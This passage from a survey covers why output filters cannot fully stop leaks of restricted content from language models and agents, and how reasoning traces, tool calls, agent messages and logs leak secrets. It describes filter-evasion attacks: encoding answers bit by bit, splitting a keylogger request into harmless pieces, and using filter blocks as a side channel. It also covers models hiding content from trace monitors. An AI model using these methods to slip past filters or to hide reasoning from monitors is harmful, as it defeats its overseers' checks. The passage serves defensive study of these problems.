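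An attacker who gets an answer past a filter may get a wrong one, though, because evading the filter lowers the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

HaloGuard's figures may be too high for a different reason. Lenin and colleagues built the second phase of training partly from mistakes the filter had made on the six test benchmarks, though they excluded the test items themselves. They also chose the alarm thresholds on those benchmarks. Choosing the thresholds on half the data and testing on the other half lowered the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, only from 83.6 to 83.3. That check doesn't remove any advantage from the training examples. On one benchmark of adversarial and everyday conversations,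 the filter still missed 30.1% of harmful responses. Its strength is that anyone can download it and run it beside any model.

### When a filter can be exact

Better engineering would presumably reduce these error rates, but for some rules it can never bring them to zero. Amer and colleagues describe a rule as a set of forbidden strings. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can output any finite string, as they assume, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given string is forbidden.

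One half of the proof is immediate, because if such an algorithm exists, the builder can use it as the filter. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a string w is forbidden:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until one of them produces w. The search always ends, because every string is a possible output.
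2. Give the filter that prompt together with w.
3. If the filter blocks w, then w is forbidden. Otherwise it is permitted.

An exact filter for a rule would decide that rule, so an undecidable rule has no exact filter. Any filter for an undecidable rule must make infinitely many mistakes, because finitely many could in principle be fixed with a table of corrections, which would make the filter exact. If such a filter lets nothing forbidden through, it must block infinitely many harmless outputs.

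No filter can block exactly those programs that would delete a file when run. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file once P finishes. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes, so an exact filter could be used to determine whether P finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

The theorem is weaker in practice than it may sound. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs, and a table listing the verdict for each would be an exact filter. Amer and colleagues add that when the underlying rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce the matching table. But this doesn't show that a good filter for a particular product would be impossible or expensive.

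A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings covers all but a tiny fraction δ of the probability. A filter could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never release forbidden text, and it would wrongly block an output with probability less than δ. Such a filter exists for every rule, but building it requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted.

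The argument from averages fails when an attacker chooses the outputs. If attackers account for a share α of uses, get forbidden text past the filter with probability σ, and do at least λ of damage each time they succeed, the expected damage per use is at least α × σ × λ. A low error rate on ordinary conversations does not reduce this minimum. That error rate still matters to ordinary users, whose conversations are nearly all of the traffic for most products.

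The undecidable rules in the paper concern the truth of arithmetic statements, the behaviour of programs, and messages to an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to the rule "reveals that Leeds is closing", because nobody has defined it precisely enough. No set of strings can capture leaks that show up only when someone compares several runs.

Amer and colleagues contrast a filter with a monitor of the kind Schneider studied, which can stop a program before any action. If the rule names specific actions, the monitor can be exact even where the filter cannot. For example, it can refuse a file deletion when the program attempts one, without having to predict whether the program will ever do so. The monitor must be able to see and stop every action.

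A monitor loses its advantage over an output filter when the rule forbids delivering a particular kind of text. It can exactly enforce "send no email outside the company" because the destination is visible in the action. But to enforce "send no harmful program outside the company", it has to judge whether the program is harmful before the email leaves, just as a filter would.

### Harm that no efficient filter can recognise

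A rule can be decidable and still take far too long to check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved limits of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but cannot be solved without a set amount of computation. One known construction relies on squaring a number repeatedly. Each step needs the previous result, so adding more computers doesn't help. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

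An attacker can hide a harmful request from a prompt filter by putting it inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model then can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. This is a problem for a company that wants its filter to use only a few percent of the compute that the model uses.

Ball and colleagues proved a result for output filters that is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. For every language model, there is another model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but can't be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient filter. An efficient filter is one whose running time grows at most polynomially, which rules out breaking the cryptography by brute force.

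The theorem proves that such a model and standard of harm exist, but not that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they built for the prompt theorem may look contrived. The filter also has no access to the standard of harm. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build if judging an answer is easy. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics. A recipe for a known nerve agent is far easier to recognise, so weapons knowledge is a sensible place to use filters.

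Ball and colleagues conclude that a safeguard outside the model is not enough if it lacks access to the model's architecture and weights. Their result does not rule out using a probe on hidden states, but it also does not show that such a probe would work.

### Answers in code and answers in pieces

An attacker can get restricted information past a filter without cryptography if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The employee could tell the assistant to end its booking confirmation with an exclamation mark if Leeds is closing and a full stop if it isn't. A filter that checks only the confirmation would find nothing to block in either version.

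Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theorem in *LLM Censorship*. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter doesn't know the code. They also require the filter to treat an encoded forbidden text as forbidden. If the filter permits some outputs and forbids others, there is always a code that matches a group of forbidden strings one to one with permitted strings. Any of those permitted strings could then be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that meets the requirement must permit everything or nothing.

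Even a filter that allows only two different answers can let forbidden text through. The attacker lets one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the text one bit at a time in separate conversations. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so a hundred characters at seven bits each would take 700 questions. The same limit applies whether the information is in a memo or in the model's weights.

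A filter that reads the whole exchange can flag the instruction that sets up the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict theorem doesn't cover such filters, but an attacker can encode the instruction too. They also note that models make mistakes when they follow complicated encodings, and that tools such as code interpreters remove some of this difficulty. Agents usually have such tools, so the assumption that a model can follow the encoding fits them better than it fits plain chatbots.

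Even without a code, an attacker can ask for harmless pieces and assemble them elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a malicious program that records what people type. The attacker asks in separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download a file, a function that saves keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each piece has ordinary uses, and a filter that looks at one conversation cannot detect the combination. The attacker does have to know how the pieces fit together.

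Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated the method. A small attacking model breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, puts them to a larger model, and combines the answers. The test questions were multiple-choice items on hazardous biology and chemistry, which the researchers selected because a standard safety filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged them when someone asked them directly. The same filter then checked every question and answer during the attack. To measure the leak, the researchers compared the attacking model's probability for the correct option before and after:

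leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

The factor in front makes a rise from 10% to 90% count for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

With one of the two attacking models, indirect questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 on biology and 0.48 on chemistry, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for a standard jailbreak method. The difference on chemistry was small enough to be chance. In biology, the indirect questions also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15 for the jailbreak, with about six exchanges in a typical attack. The second attacking model triggered it only 0.03 times, so a provider that watched for users with many blocked messages would rarely have noticed.

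The researchers then defined what a defence against this would have to guarantee. The expected leakage about forbidden answers must stay below a limit ε in the worst case across all possible sets of k questions and a set of assumptions about what the attacker already knows. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero under certain conditions, for instance if the model's answers are deterministic given the truth the attacker is after.

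They also describe a mechanism that meets the limit by returning the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose a builder wants to keep the total leak below half a bit over ten questions, and one answer could reveal a full bit. The limit per question is then 0.05 bits, so the system may return real answers only 5% of the time.

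An honest user gets the same blanks, and the system's expected usefulness falls to 5% wherever the builder applies the mechanism. A cleverer mechanism can preserve more usefulness, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit that holds for all of them. An honest user can learn a lot only if their question has little overlap with the forbidden one, or if the answer points towards permitted conclusions, so a toxicologist would lose much more than someone who wants help with a poem.

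Few companies would accept a model that stays silent 95% of the time. An ordinary filter reduces the model's usefulness much less, but it also guarantees much less protection. It makes direct requests unreliable, so an attacker has to plan, ask repeatedly and check the results. This helps against people who lack the expertise to assemble the pieces, who are the main concern of Sharma and colleagues, but it does little to protect a secret that fits in three bits.

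### What a block reveals

Suppose the company gives its filter a copy of the memo, and the filter blocks any answer that states the memo's contents. The employee asks the assistant to write "The Bristol office is closing", and it does. It also writes the same sentence about York. When the employee asks for the sentence about Leeds, the assistant says it can't help, so the employee can infer that the memo says the Leeds office is closing.

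The assistant may never have opened the memo in any of these conversations. The filter leaks the information because whether it blocks an answer depends on which office the memo names. Three requests are enough to identify the office if each one names half of the remaining candidates. A streaming filter can reveal more, because the point where the text stops shows which words triggered the block.

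Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, demonstrated attacks of this type on real systems. Some providers use filters to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. If an attacker gets the model to produce a text and the filter blocks it, the text was probably in the training data. The researchers found this test nearly perfect in their experiments and used it to determine the exact cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

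Researchers extracted private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model by exploiting a filter on its output. The filter had to recognise the keys to block them, so an attacker could use it to check guesses. The attacker had to know how the protected text began, but the attack worked even for keys that the model had not memorised and could not have revealed without the filter.

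Filters that compare requests from different users have a similar weakness. A provider may use them to catch an attacker who spreads an attack over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can send carefully chosen requests and learn from the rejections what other people have asked.

A builder can reduce this leak by making the filter depend on the topic instead of the secret. If the filter blocks every statement that any office is closing, the employee gets the same refusal for all eight offices and can't tell which one the memo names. The refusals may still suggest that a closure is planned, unless the company has always had this rule. The rule also stops the assistant from discussing closures that are already public.

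Classifiers for dangerous knowledge mostly work by topic already. When one blocks a question about producing a chemical weapon, it reveals that the subject is restricted, which the attacker almost certainly knew. Each block still helps attackers improve their prompts by showing that a particular wording failed.

The random blanks that Glukhov and colleagues propose also avoid the problem, because the system decides whether to return a blank without looking at the answer. A blank therefore tells the employee nothing about Leeds.

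## Restricted content in reasoning traces

A filter on the answer usually doesn't check the reasoning trace a model writes first. With the Leeds memo in its prompt, the booking assistant may discuss the closure several times in its trace, then send the employee a confirmation that gives no hint of it. Most research on such leaks concerns run-time secrets like the memo, but dangerous knowledge from a model's weights can appear in traces too.

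### Why models write secrets down

The memo is already in the prompt, so copying a line from it into the trace adds no information, but it puts the relevant fact next to the step that needs it.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They tested 13 open models, eight of them reasoning models, as personal assistants. In the main test, a model received an invented person's profile with 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, along with a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and a question asking for one of the fields. It was supposed to share the field only if the task required it. For example, it could give the person's age for a doctor's appointment but not for a restaurant booking. The researchers also told the model to write placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning.

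The reasoning models mostly did not follow that last instruction. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or less, and DeepSeek-R1 used one in 5%. The models wrote at least one real value in 19% to 78% of traces, and for six of them the share was close to half.

The researchers then read 100 leaking traces to find out why they leaked. In 74.8% of cases the cause was plain recollection, in which the model restated the one value in question. Asked for the user's age, for example, it would write that the user is 34 before considering whether to share it. In another 16.5% the model restated several values, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name. Green and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant.

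Recollection also seems to help models use the data. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) asked models for facts computed from another person's record, such as the age difference between that person and the user. Each question came in two versions, with one field of the record changed so that the correct answer changed. A guessing model would rarely get both right. Qwen3 8B got both right in 19% of pairs without reasoning and 75% with it. In its traces, the model retrieved the birth date or diagnosis and worked out the answer from there.

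Leaks in answers had more varied causes. Green and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that the most common cause, at 39.8%, was the model misjudging what the task or situation called for. In 10.9%, the model assumed that anyone who asked could be trusted. Only 9.4% came from the model repeating its reasoning in the answer, so cleaning up the trace would leave most leaks in answers in place.

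### Who can read a trace

Some applications display the reasoning trace to the user. Developers may see it in a dashboard even when users can't, and logs and analytics systems often keep a copy (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*).

The model itself may include reasoning in its answer. Green and colleagues searched answers for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Okay" or "I need to", and found reasoning in 5.55% of them. The rate reached 26.4% for one model, s1. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was booking a restaurant table and used a placeholder for the user's age in its trace. It correctly refused to reveal the age, but then started reasoning again inside the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

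An attacker can also ask the model for its reasoning trace. Green and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to repeat its reasoning, and compared the result with a similar attack on the prompt itself. In 24.7% of cases, the extracted reasoning contained at least one private field that the attack on the prompt had missed.

Restricted content can also leak when a program sends old reasoning back to the model. Otroshi Shahreza looked at conversations in which the first reasoning trace had leaked someone's record but the answer had not. The program then removed that record from the prompt, leaving it only in the old reasoning, and the user asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while most of the other models almost never did.

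### Discreet answers and leaky traces

*Leaky Thoughts* found that reasoning usually made models better at their tasks but didn't reliably reduce how much private information they leaked. In the main test, all four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more than Qwen itself, one of them by 27 percentage points.

Green and colleagues also varied how long three models reasoned. They inserted a phrase such as "But, wait" whenever a model was about to finish early, and cut off the reasoning at the chosen length. When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy of the answers improved by 9.85 points on average. But the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points, which a test of the answers alone would have missed. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld data that the task required. The researchers suspect that repeated prompts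 to reconsider made the models less likely to share anything.

Tests by Otroshi Shahreza in November 2026 show that some newer open models still leak restricted content in their reasoning traces. The models acted as assistants for organisations such as a hospital or a tax office. Each prompt contained the records of three invented people, one of whom was the logged-in user, and a rule against telling that user about the other two. Across the four model families that can reason before answering, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked protected data in the trace but not in the final answer.

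Qwen3 8B leaked in 55% of its answers without reasoning and 42% with it, but with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked in either the answer or the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers, but counting traces, it exposed records in half of its replies. Gemma 4 31B did so in only 3%, so leaky traces are not inevitable. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

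Both studies used open models, partly because many commercial ones do not show their raw traces. The percentages may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

### Redacting the trace

One repair is to edit the trace before the model uses it. Green and colleagues built a procedure called RANA, short for "reason, anonymise, answer":

1. The model reasons as usual, and the program pauses it at the end of the trace.
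2. A detector based on another model, GPT-4o-mini, finds private values and replaces each with a placeholder.
3. The original model reads the edited trace and writes its answer.

On average, the privacy of the answers rose by 3.13 points and usefulness fell by 8.13. The privacy figure doesn't cover the reasoning trace. The procedure also removes whatever the detector finds there, which is the main reason to use it.

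The results varied a lot between models. One model's privacy score rose by 10 points while its usefulness score fell by 3, but QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 gained no privacy. A follow-up experiment showed that those two tended to use the personal data in the prompt rather than the placeholders in the trace, so the placeholders had no effect on their answers.

Das and colleagues object that redaction moves the risk to the detector, which has to read everything the trace reveals. Redaction is in effect an output filter for the trace and has the same weaknesses. For example, it could let through "Better to avoid Leeds", because the only name in it is a city where the employee knows the company has an office, and the assistant needs that name to book rooms.

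### Changing what the model writes

Three other repairs try to stop the model from writing the secret in the first place.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treat leaks as a failure to follow instructions while reasoning. They trained six models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on school maths problems with added instructions about the trace, such as using bullet points or the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training concerned privacy. If the models learned to follow instructions about their reasoning, they should also follow an instruction to keep secrets out of it.

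The training changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights that a program can attach and remove. The adapter that worked best for traces made the models worse at following instructions in their answers. Puerto and colleagues therefore attach one adapter while the model reasons and swap in another when it starts to answer.

Das and colleagues trained models to reason without restating protected details. For the training, they wrote 350 medical and financial questions containing invented personal data, each with an example answer and reasoning trace. They compared this training with using a long prompt to instruct the model to replace all personal data with placeholders before reasoning.

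SALT, which Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) presented in *SALT*, involves no training. It edits one of the model's hidden states. The researchers collected the hidden state at the last token of many prompts, then averaged the states that preceded leaking traces (μ_leak) and those that preceded clean ones (μ_clean). The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction s associated with leaking:

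s = (μ_leak − μ_clean) / ‖μ_leak − μ_clean‖

When the model runs, the program changes the hidden state h at the last prompt token, in the final layer only:

h′ = h + λs

A negative λ moves the state away from the leaking average. The researchers chose the size of λ using separate examples, because too large a shift could damage the reasoning.

| Repair | Example of its effect on traces | Cost in usefulness |
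|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions in the trace (Puerto and colleagues) | Qwen 3 14B's trace privacy score on a password test rose from 12 to 90 out of 100 | The same model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 45% to 28% |
| Training on sanitised traces (Das and colleagues) | Personal data fell from 12.1% to 1.3% of the tokens in Phi-4's traces | Phi-4's usefulness score fell by 0.8 points out of 100 |
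| Steering activations (Batra and colleagues) | The share of QwQ-32B's traces that leaked fell from 72.7% to 59.5% | None for QwQ-32B, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.758 to 0.710 |

The first method has the largest effect on whether a secret appears at all. It improved privacy by an average of about 22 points on each of two benchmarks, counting traces and answers together. But every model lost 14 to 19 points of accuracy on maths. Puerto and colleagues attribute this partly to their small training set and partly to a known conflict between reasoning well and following instructions. The smallest model's privacy score on the password test also fell from 42 to 23.

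The small trade-off reported by Das and colleagues is encouraging, but their measure can make a leak look small. They divide the number of trace tokens that contain personal data by the length of the trace. A four-token password in a 2,000-token trace counts as 0.2%, even though anyone who reads the trace gets the whole password. Their two ways of scoring privacy also gave different results for Phi-4. Training did better than prompting by token count, but a model acting as judge rated prompting higher.

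SALT is the easiest of the three to add to an existing open model, but it did not prevent most of the leaks. On the smallest model tested, it reduced the share of leaking traces by nearly a third, from 7.7% to 5.3%. However, that model scored only about 0.1 out of 1 for usefulness with or without SALT, so the result is weak evidence of how SALT would affect a useful assistant.

None of these repairs does much yet to restrict dangerous knowledge. Green and colleagues cite earlier studies in which open models often wrote harmful material in their traces even when the final answers were safe. Redacting this material would require a classifier like those used on answers.

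### Hiding the trace

The simplest fix is to hide the trace from the user. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because it can reason exactly as before. Many commercial providers return a summary, an encrypted block or both instead of the raw text.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can still leak restricted content. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the password test that Puerto and colleagues later used. A model holds a secret and a password, and may reveal the secret only to someone who supplies the password. In 500 direct requests without the correct password, Gemini 2.5 Flash never leaked the secret or the password in its answer. But the summaries of its reasoning, which Google's service returned to the caller, often contained the password. When one user asked for a campfire story and admitted forgetting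 the password, the summary included the password, followed by an explanation of why the model had to refuse.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could recover hidden, encrypted traces from major providers, and that some of the traces contained personal data and credentials.

Even if the encryption holds, it only limits who can read the trace. The model has still written the secret down and can repeat it in an answer. Sam and colleagues recommend hiding traces where safety matters, but also suggest it may be better not to give the model the secret.

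Denning's labels give a stricter rule for who may see a trace. A trace that draws on the memo is at least as restricted as the memo, so only the directors should be able to read it. The employee couldn't open the trace, and the model wouldn't have to keep the memo's contents out of it. Ideally the same rule would cover summaries, dashboards and logs.

### Clean traces and monitoring

Developers have good reason to want informative traces, because they use other models to monitor an agent's actions and reasoning and catch it before it does something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to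 detect an intention to misbehave. It also warns that this opportunity may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their choices affect it.

Training a model to leave things out of its trace is one such choice. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier research on training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. This training was meant to suppress misbehaviour, but it can teach a model to disguise it instead, so the monitor flags less misbehaviour even though it continues.

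Teaching a model to follow privacy instructions does not necessarily have the same effect. Puerto and colleagues trained on examples of compliant traces rather than against a monitor, partly to avoid this problem. It is still unknown how much pressure of this kind a trace can take before it stops being useful to a monitor.

The conflict between privacy and monitoring is hard to avoid. To protect privacy, a model should be able to leave specified content out of its trace when told to, but it could use the same ability to leave out evidence of misconduct that monitors need.

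Recent models omit specified content from their reasoning traces more successfully than older ones, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, according to a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The tests involved explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

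AISI also measured how much models can work out without writing any reasoning. According to the same account, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Leaving Leeds off a list of eight offices takes far less work than solving these problems.

A builder can reduce the conflict by leaving the raw trace unedited and limiting who can read it. A monitor with clearance to read the memo could check the full reasoning while the employee sees only the answer. However, the monitor then also has access to the secret, and its check still depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

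A clean trace does not show that the model never computed the restricted content. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept using personal data from the prompt after RANA removed it from their traces. SALT changes the hidden state at one token in one layer, so the states the model computed while reading the memo remain. After Puerto and colleagues' training, Qwen 3 14B rarely wrote secrets in its traces on the password test, but it gave the confidential information to 83% of users who entered the right password. In most of those cases, it presumably took the information directly from the prompt.

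A better check is the comparison that noninterference is based on. A tester runs the assistant again with a memo that names Bristol and sees whether the offices on offer change.

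## Restricted content in tool calls, messages between agents and logs

Much of what an agent writes goes to other software and never reaches the user. Suppose the booking assistant hands the room search to a second agent. The assistant uses everything in its prompt to write the instructions, so it may write "Find a room for 12 on Tuesday, but not in Leeds, which closes in June." The second agent repeats part of this in a search query and saves the rest to a memory that both agents use. Logging software copies every step. The employee receives a confirmation for a room in York, and a filter on that confirmation finds nothing restricted.

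None of this requires an attacker. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar chain in software development, where an agent finds an access key that it does not need for its task. The key enters a context shared by several agents and can reappear in summaries, generated code, logs or the final answer.

### Leaks behind a clean answer

El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak to measure how often run-time secrets leak this way. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each contains a task, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment, and typically 29 private fields. Two experts rated how necessary each field was, and a typical task needed only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out the scenarios both as a single agent and as a pair in which one agent coordinated the other. After excluding 21 failed runs,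 the researchers had 4,979, each with both versions.

AgentLeak searched for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers, and used a language model to look for paraphrases. It counted a channel as leaking if the channel contained at least one field the task did not need. AgentLeak can record seven channels, but the full test covered three.

| Channel | Share of runs that leaked |
|---|---|
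| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| At least one of the three, two agents | 68.9% |

The pair looks safer than the single agent if only the answers are checked, though the researchers caution that the coordinator also received a more structured prompt, which may have made its answers shorter. But in 41.7% of runs, the pair gave a clean answer after leaking something in a message or in memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this the share of violations that an audit of answers would miss, but it is a share of all two-agent runs. Of the runs that leaked anywhere, such an audit would miss about 60%.

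Training a model to be discreet with users only partly prevents leaks to other agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its answers and 28.1% of its messages to the other agent. GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of its answers and 76.8% of its messages.

The researchers checked tool arguments on a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model. Unneeded fields appeared in 62% of scenarios for GPT-4o-mini and 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other models in between. Logs leaked data even more often, because they also contained the model's reasoning about data it did not send. In a separate demonstration, the researchers deliberately wrote a bad instruction into an investment app, telling its agents to verify a client's bank account number with the calculator tool. Each of the five models ran the app once. Four sent private data to a tool, but none revealed any in the final answer.

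An output filter usually checks only the agent's final answer, so it doesn't stop leaks through tool calls, messages between agents or logs. In one set of scenarios without attacks, a filter reduced leaks in answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%. Adding privacy instructions to the agent's prompt, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* calls the main approach to the problem, reduced leaks in answers to 19% but leaks in messages and memory only to 29%.

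### What counts as a leak

The rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A typical scenario has 26 fields that the task does not need, and sharing any one of them counts toward the rate. The second agent also belongs to the same system, so an unneeded field in a message may not reach anyone new. El Yagoubi and colleagues don't equate such sharing with a breach, but they argue that data protection law may still forbid it.

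The 68.8% figure also depends on the test setup. In a smaller test, four popular agent frameworks leaked in 28% to 35% of attack-free runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks included in half of the main test's scenarios, but messages in the main test leaked in 69.3% of attack-free runs and 66.3% of runs with a strong attack. Something else must explain the difference, so neither rate reliably predicts how often a given company's agents will leak.

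A fairer measure would count a leak only when the recipient has no right to the information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* does this for 485 scenarios and varies how the agents are connected. The share of private values that appeared somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across arrangements. But disclosure to agents that had joined only because the system grew rose from 0% in the smallest system, which had no added agents, to as much as 52.2%. The same message can therefore be harmless in a system of two agents and a violation in a system of seven. The software framework made an even larger difference, changing the leak rate by a factor of 150 when the arrangement stayed the same.

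Models may also leak more private data when the prompt describes the recipient as an AI agent. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models with the same private records and handling rules, changing only the description of the recipient. With plain-text replies, models leaked data in 83.3% of cases when the prompt described a human user and 94.8% when it described an AI agent. The difference almost vanished when the models had to reply in a structured data format. Most of the requests were designed to extract data, and a set of ordinary requests produced leaks in only 12% of cases.

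A follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that the recipient does not have to be an AI for the model to reveal more. The model revealed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent, though the last two figures were too close to tell apart. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm any effect.

### Newer models and ordinary requests

All the models in AgentLeak date from 2024. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four other models, including MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-plus. Their experiments show how much the content an agent uses can differ from what an outsider recovers.

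In one experiment, an agent with access to five private items wrote tool calls whose arguments an attacker could read. When the prompts tried to extract the items, the arguments leaked something in 27% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. When the prompts set the same task without asking for the items, the arguments leaked something in 0% to 2.7% of attempts. Agents that looked up past records in a memory leaked much more, with every extraction attempt recovering everything they had looked up.

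Document search was in between, with most attempts recovering something but few recovering everything. When the system retrieved four documents at a time instead of two, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something on every attempt, but the share of attempts that recovered the full set fell from 21% to about 6%. So putting more restricted content in the prompt doesn't always give an outsider a complete copy.

Huang and colleagues' 2.7% is far below AgentLeak's 62% to 86% for tool arguments. They used a small artificial workflow and counted only items that matched after some standardising, whereas AgentLeak counted paraphrases of any field the task didn't need and included attacks. When Huang and colleagues labelled 200 outputs by hand, they found 100 that gave away private content, 12 of which had no exact match. Those 12 are too few to explain the gap, so most of it probably comes from differences between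 the tasks.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary conversation between agents. In each of its 4,410 pairings, an invented person's agent contacted another agent that played a role such as a landlord or a psychiatrist. The sending agent knew an average of 147 facts about its user, and GPT-5 labelled which were appropriate to share for each task. Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families acted as senders. Over six turns, they fully revealed about 1% to 5% of the facts they should have withheld.

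The 3% rate can't be compared directly with the 68.8%, because it counts facts and AgentLeak counts conversations. If 100 of the 147 facts should be kept from the landlord, a 3% rate means that the agent told the landlord three of them. Under AgentLeak's rule, the conversation would count as a leak even if the agent had disclosed only one.

The models that shared more of the necessary facts also leaked more. None combined a high score for completing the task with a low leak rate, and even the best shared less than half of what the task required. Longer conversations made some models worse. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the inappropriate facts in one turn and 4.9% in six, although Qwen3-8B hardly changed. (One of the paper's tables prints these rates ten times higher, apparently by mistake.)

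Privacy instructions worked much better here than in AgentLeak. They reduced leaks by about 61% on average with almost no loss of necessary facts, while an instruction to complete the task no matter what increased leaks by 39%. A builder who relies on a prompt would have to test it on the actual agents, since results vary this much between systems.

### What a log records

An agent can reach the same result by many routes, so engineers need a record of each run to find out why it failed. The record consists of spans, each describing one timed step. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that the agent's run, each model call and each tool call become separate spans, and that engineers use them to trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it. For the booking assistant, the process would look like this:

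1. The employee's request arrives, and the logging software opens a span for the whole run.
2. Each model call adds a span with the model's name and the number of tokens. If the builder has turned on content recording, the span also holds the full prompt and reply.
3. Each tool call adds a span with the tool's name and, again optionally, its arguments and result.
4. The software sends the spans to a database, often at another company, where staff search them through a dashboard.

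Each prompt includes the previous one, so a log that records content stores the same text repeatedly. If the assistant calls the model six times after finding the memo, the log holds the memo in six prompts and once more as a search result.

Many logging tools follow the open standard OpenTelemetry. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats prompts and outputs as sensitive and recommends that software not record them unless the builder opts in.

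| Step | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the builder opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model, settings, token counts, reason the model stopped, errors | Instructions, full message history, model output |
| Document search | That a search took place, errors | Search query, identifiers of the documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name and description, call number, errors | Arguments and result |

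These recommendations are still under development, and some products, including OpenAI's toolkit, record content by default. The default columns can also reveal restricted content. For example, if the assistant calls an external room-hire tool only when an office is about to close, a reader can infer the closure from the tool's name in the log.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes continuous logging of an agent's operations, reasoning and context so that people can monitor it for security problems. El Yagoubi and colleagues also recommend logging every channel before deployment, since a company can't find leaks between agents without a record of their messages. However, that record also contains the leaked fields.

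### Who can read it, and for how long

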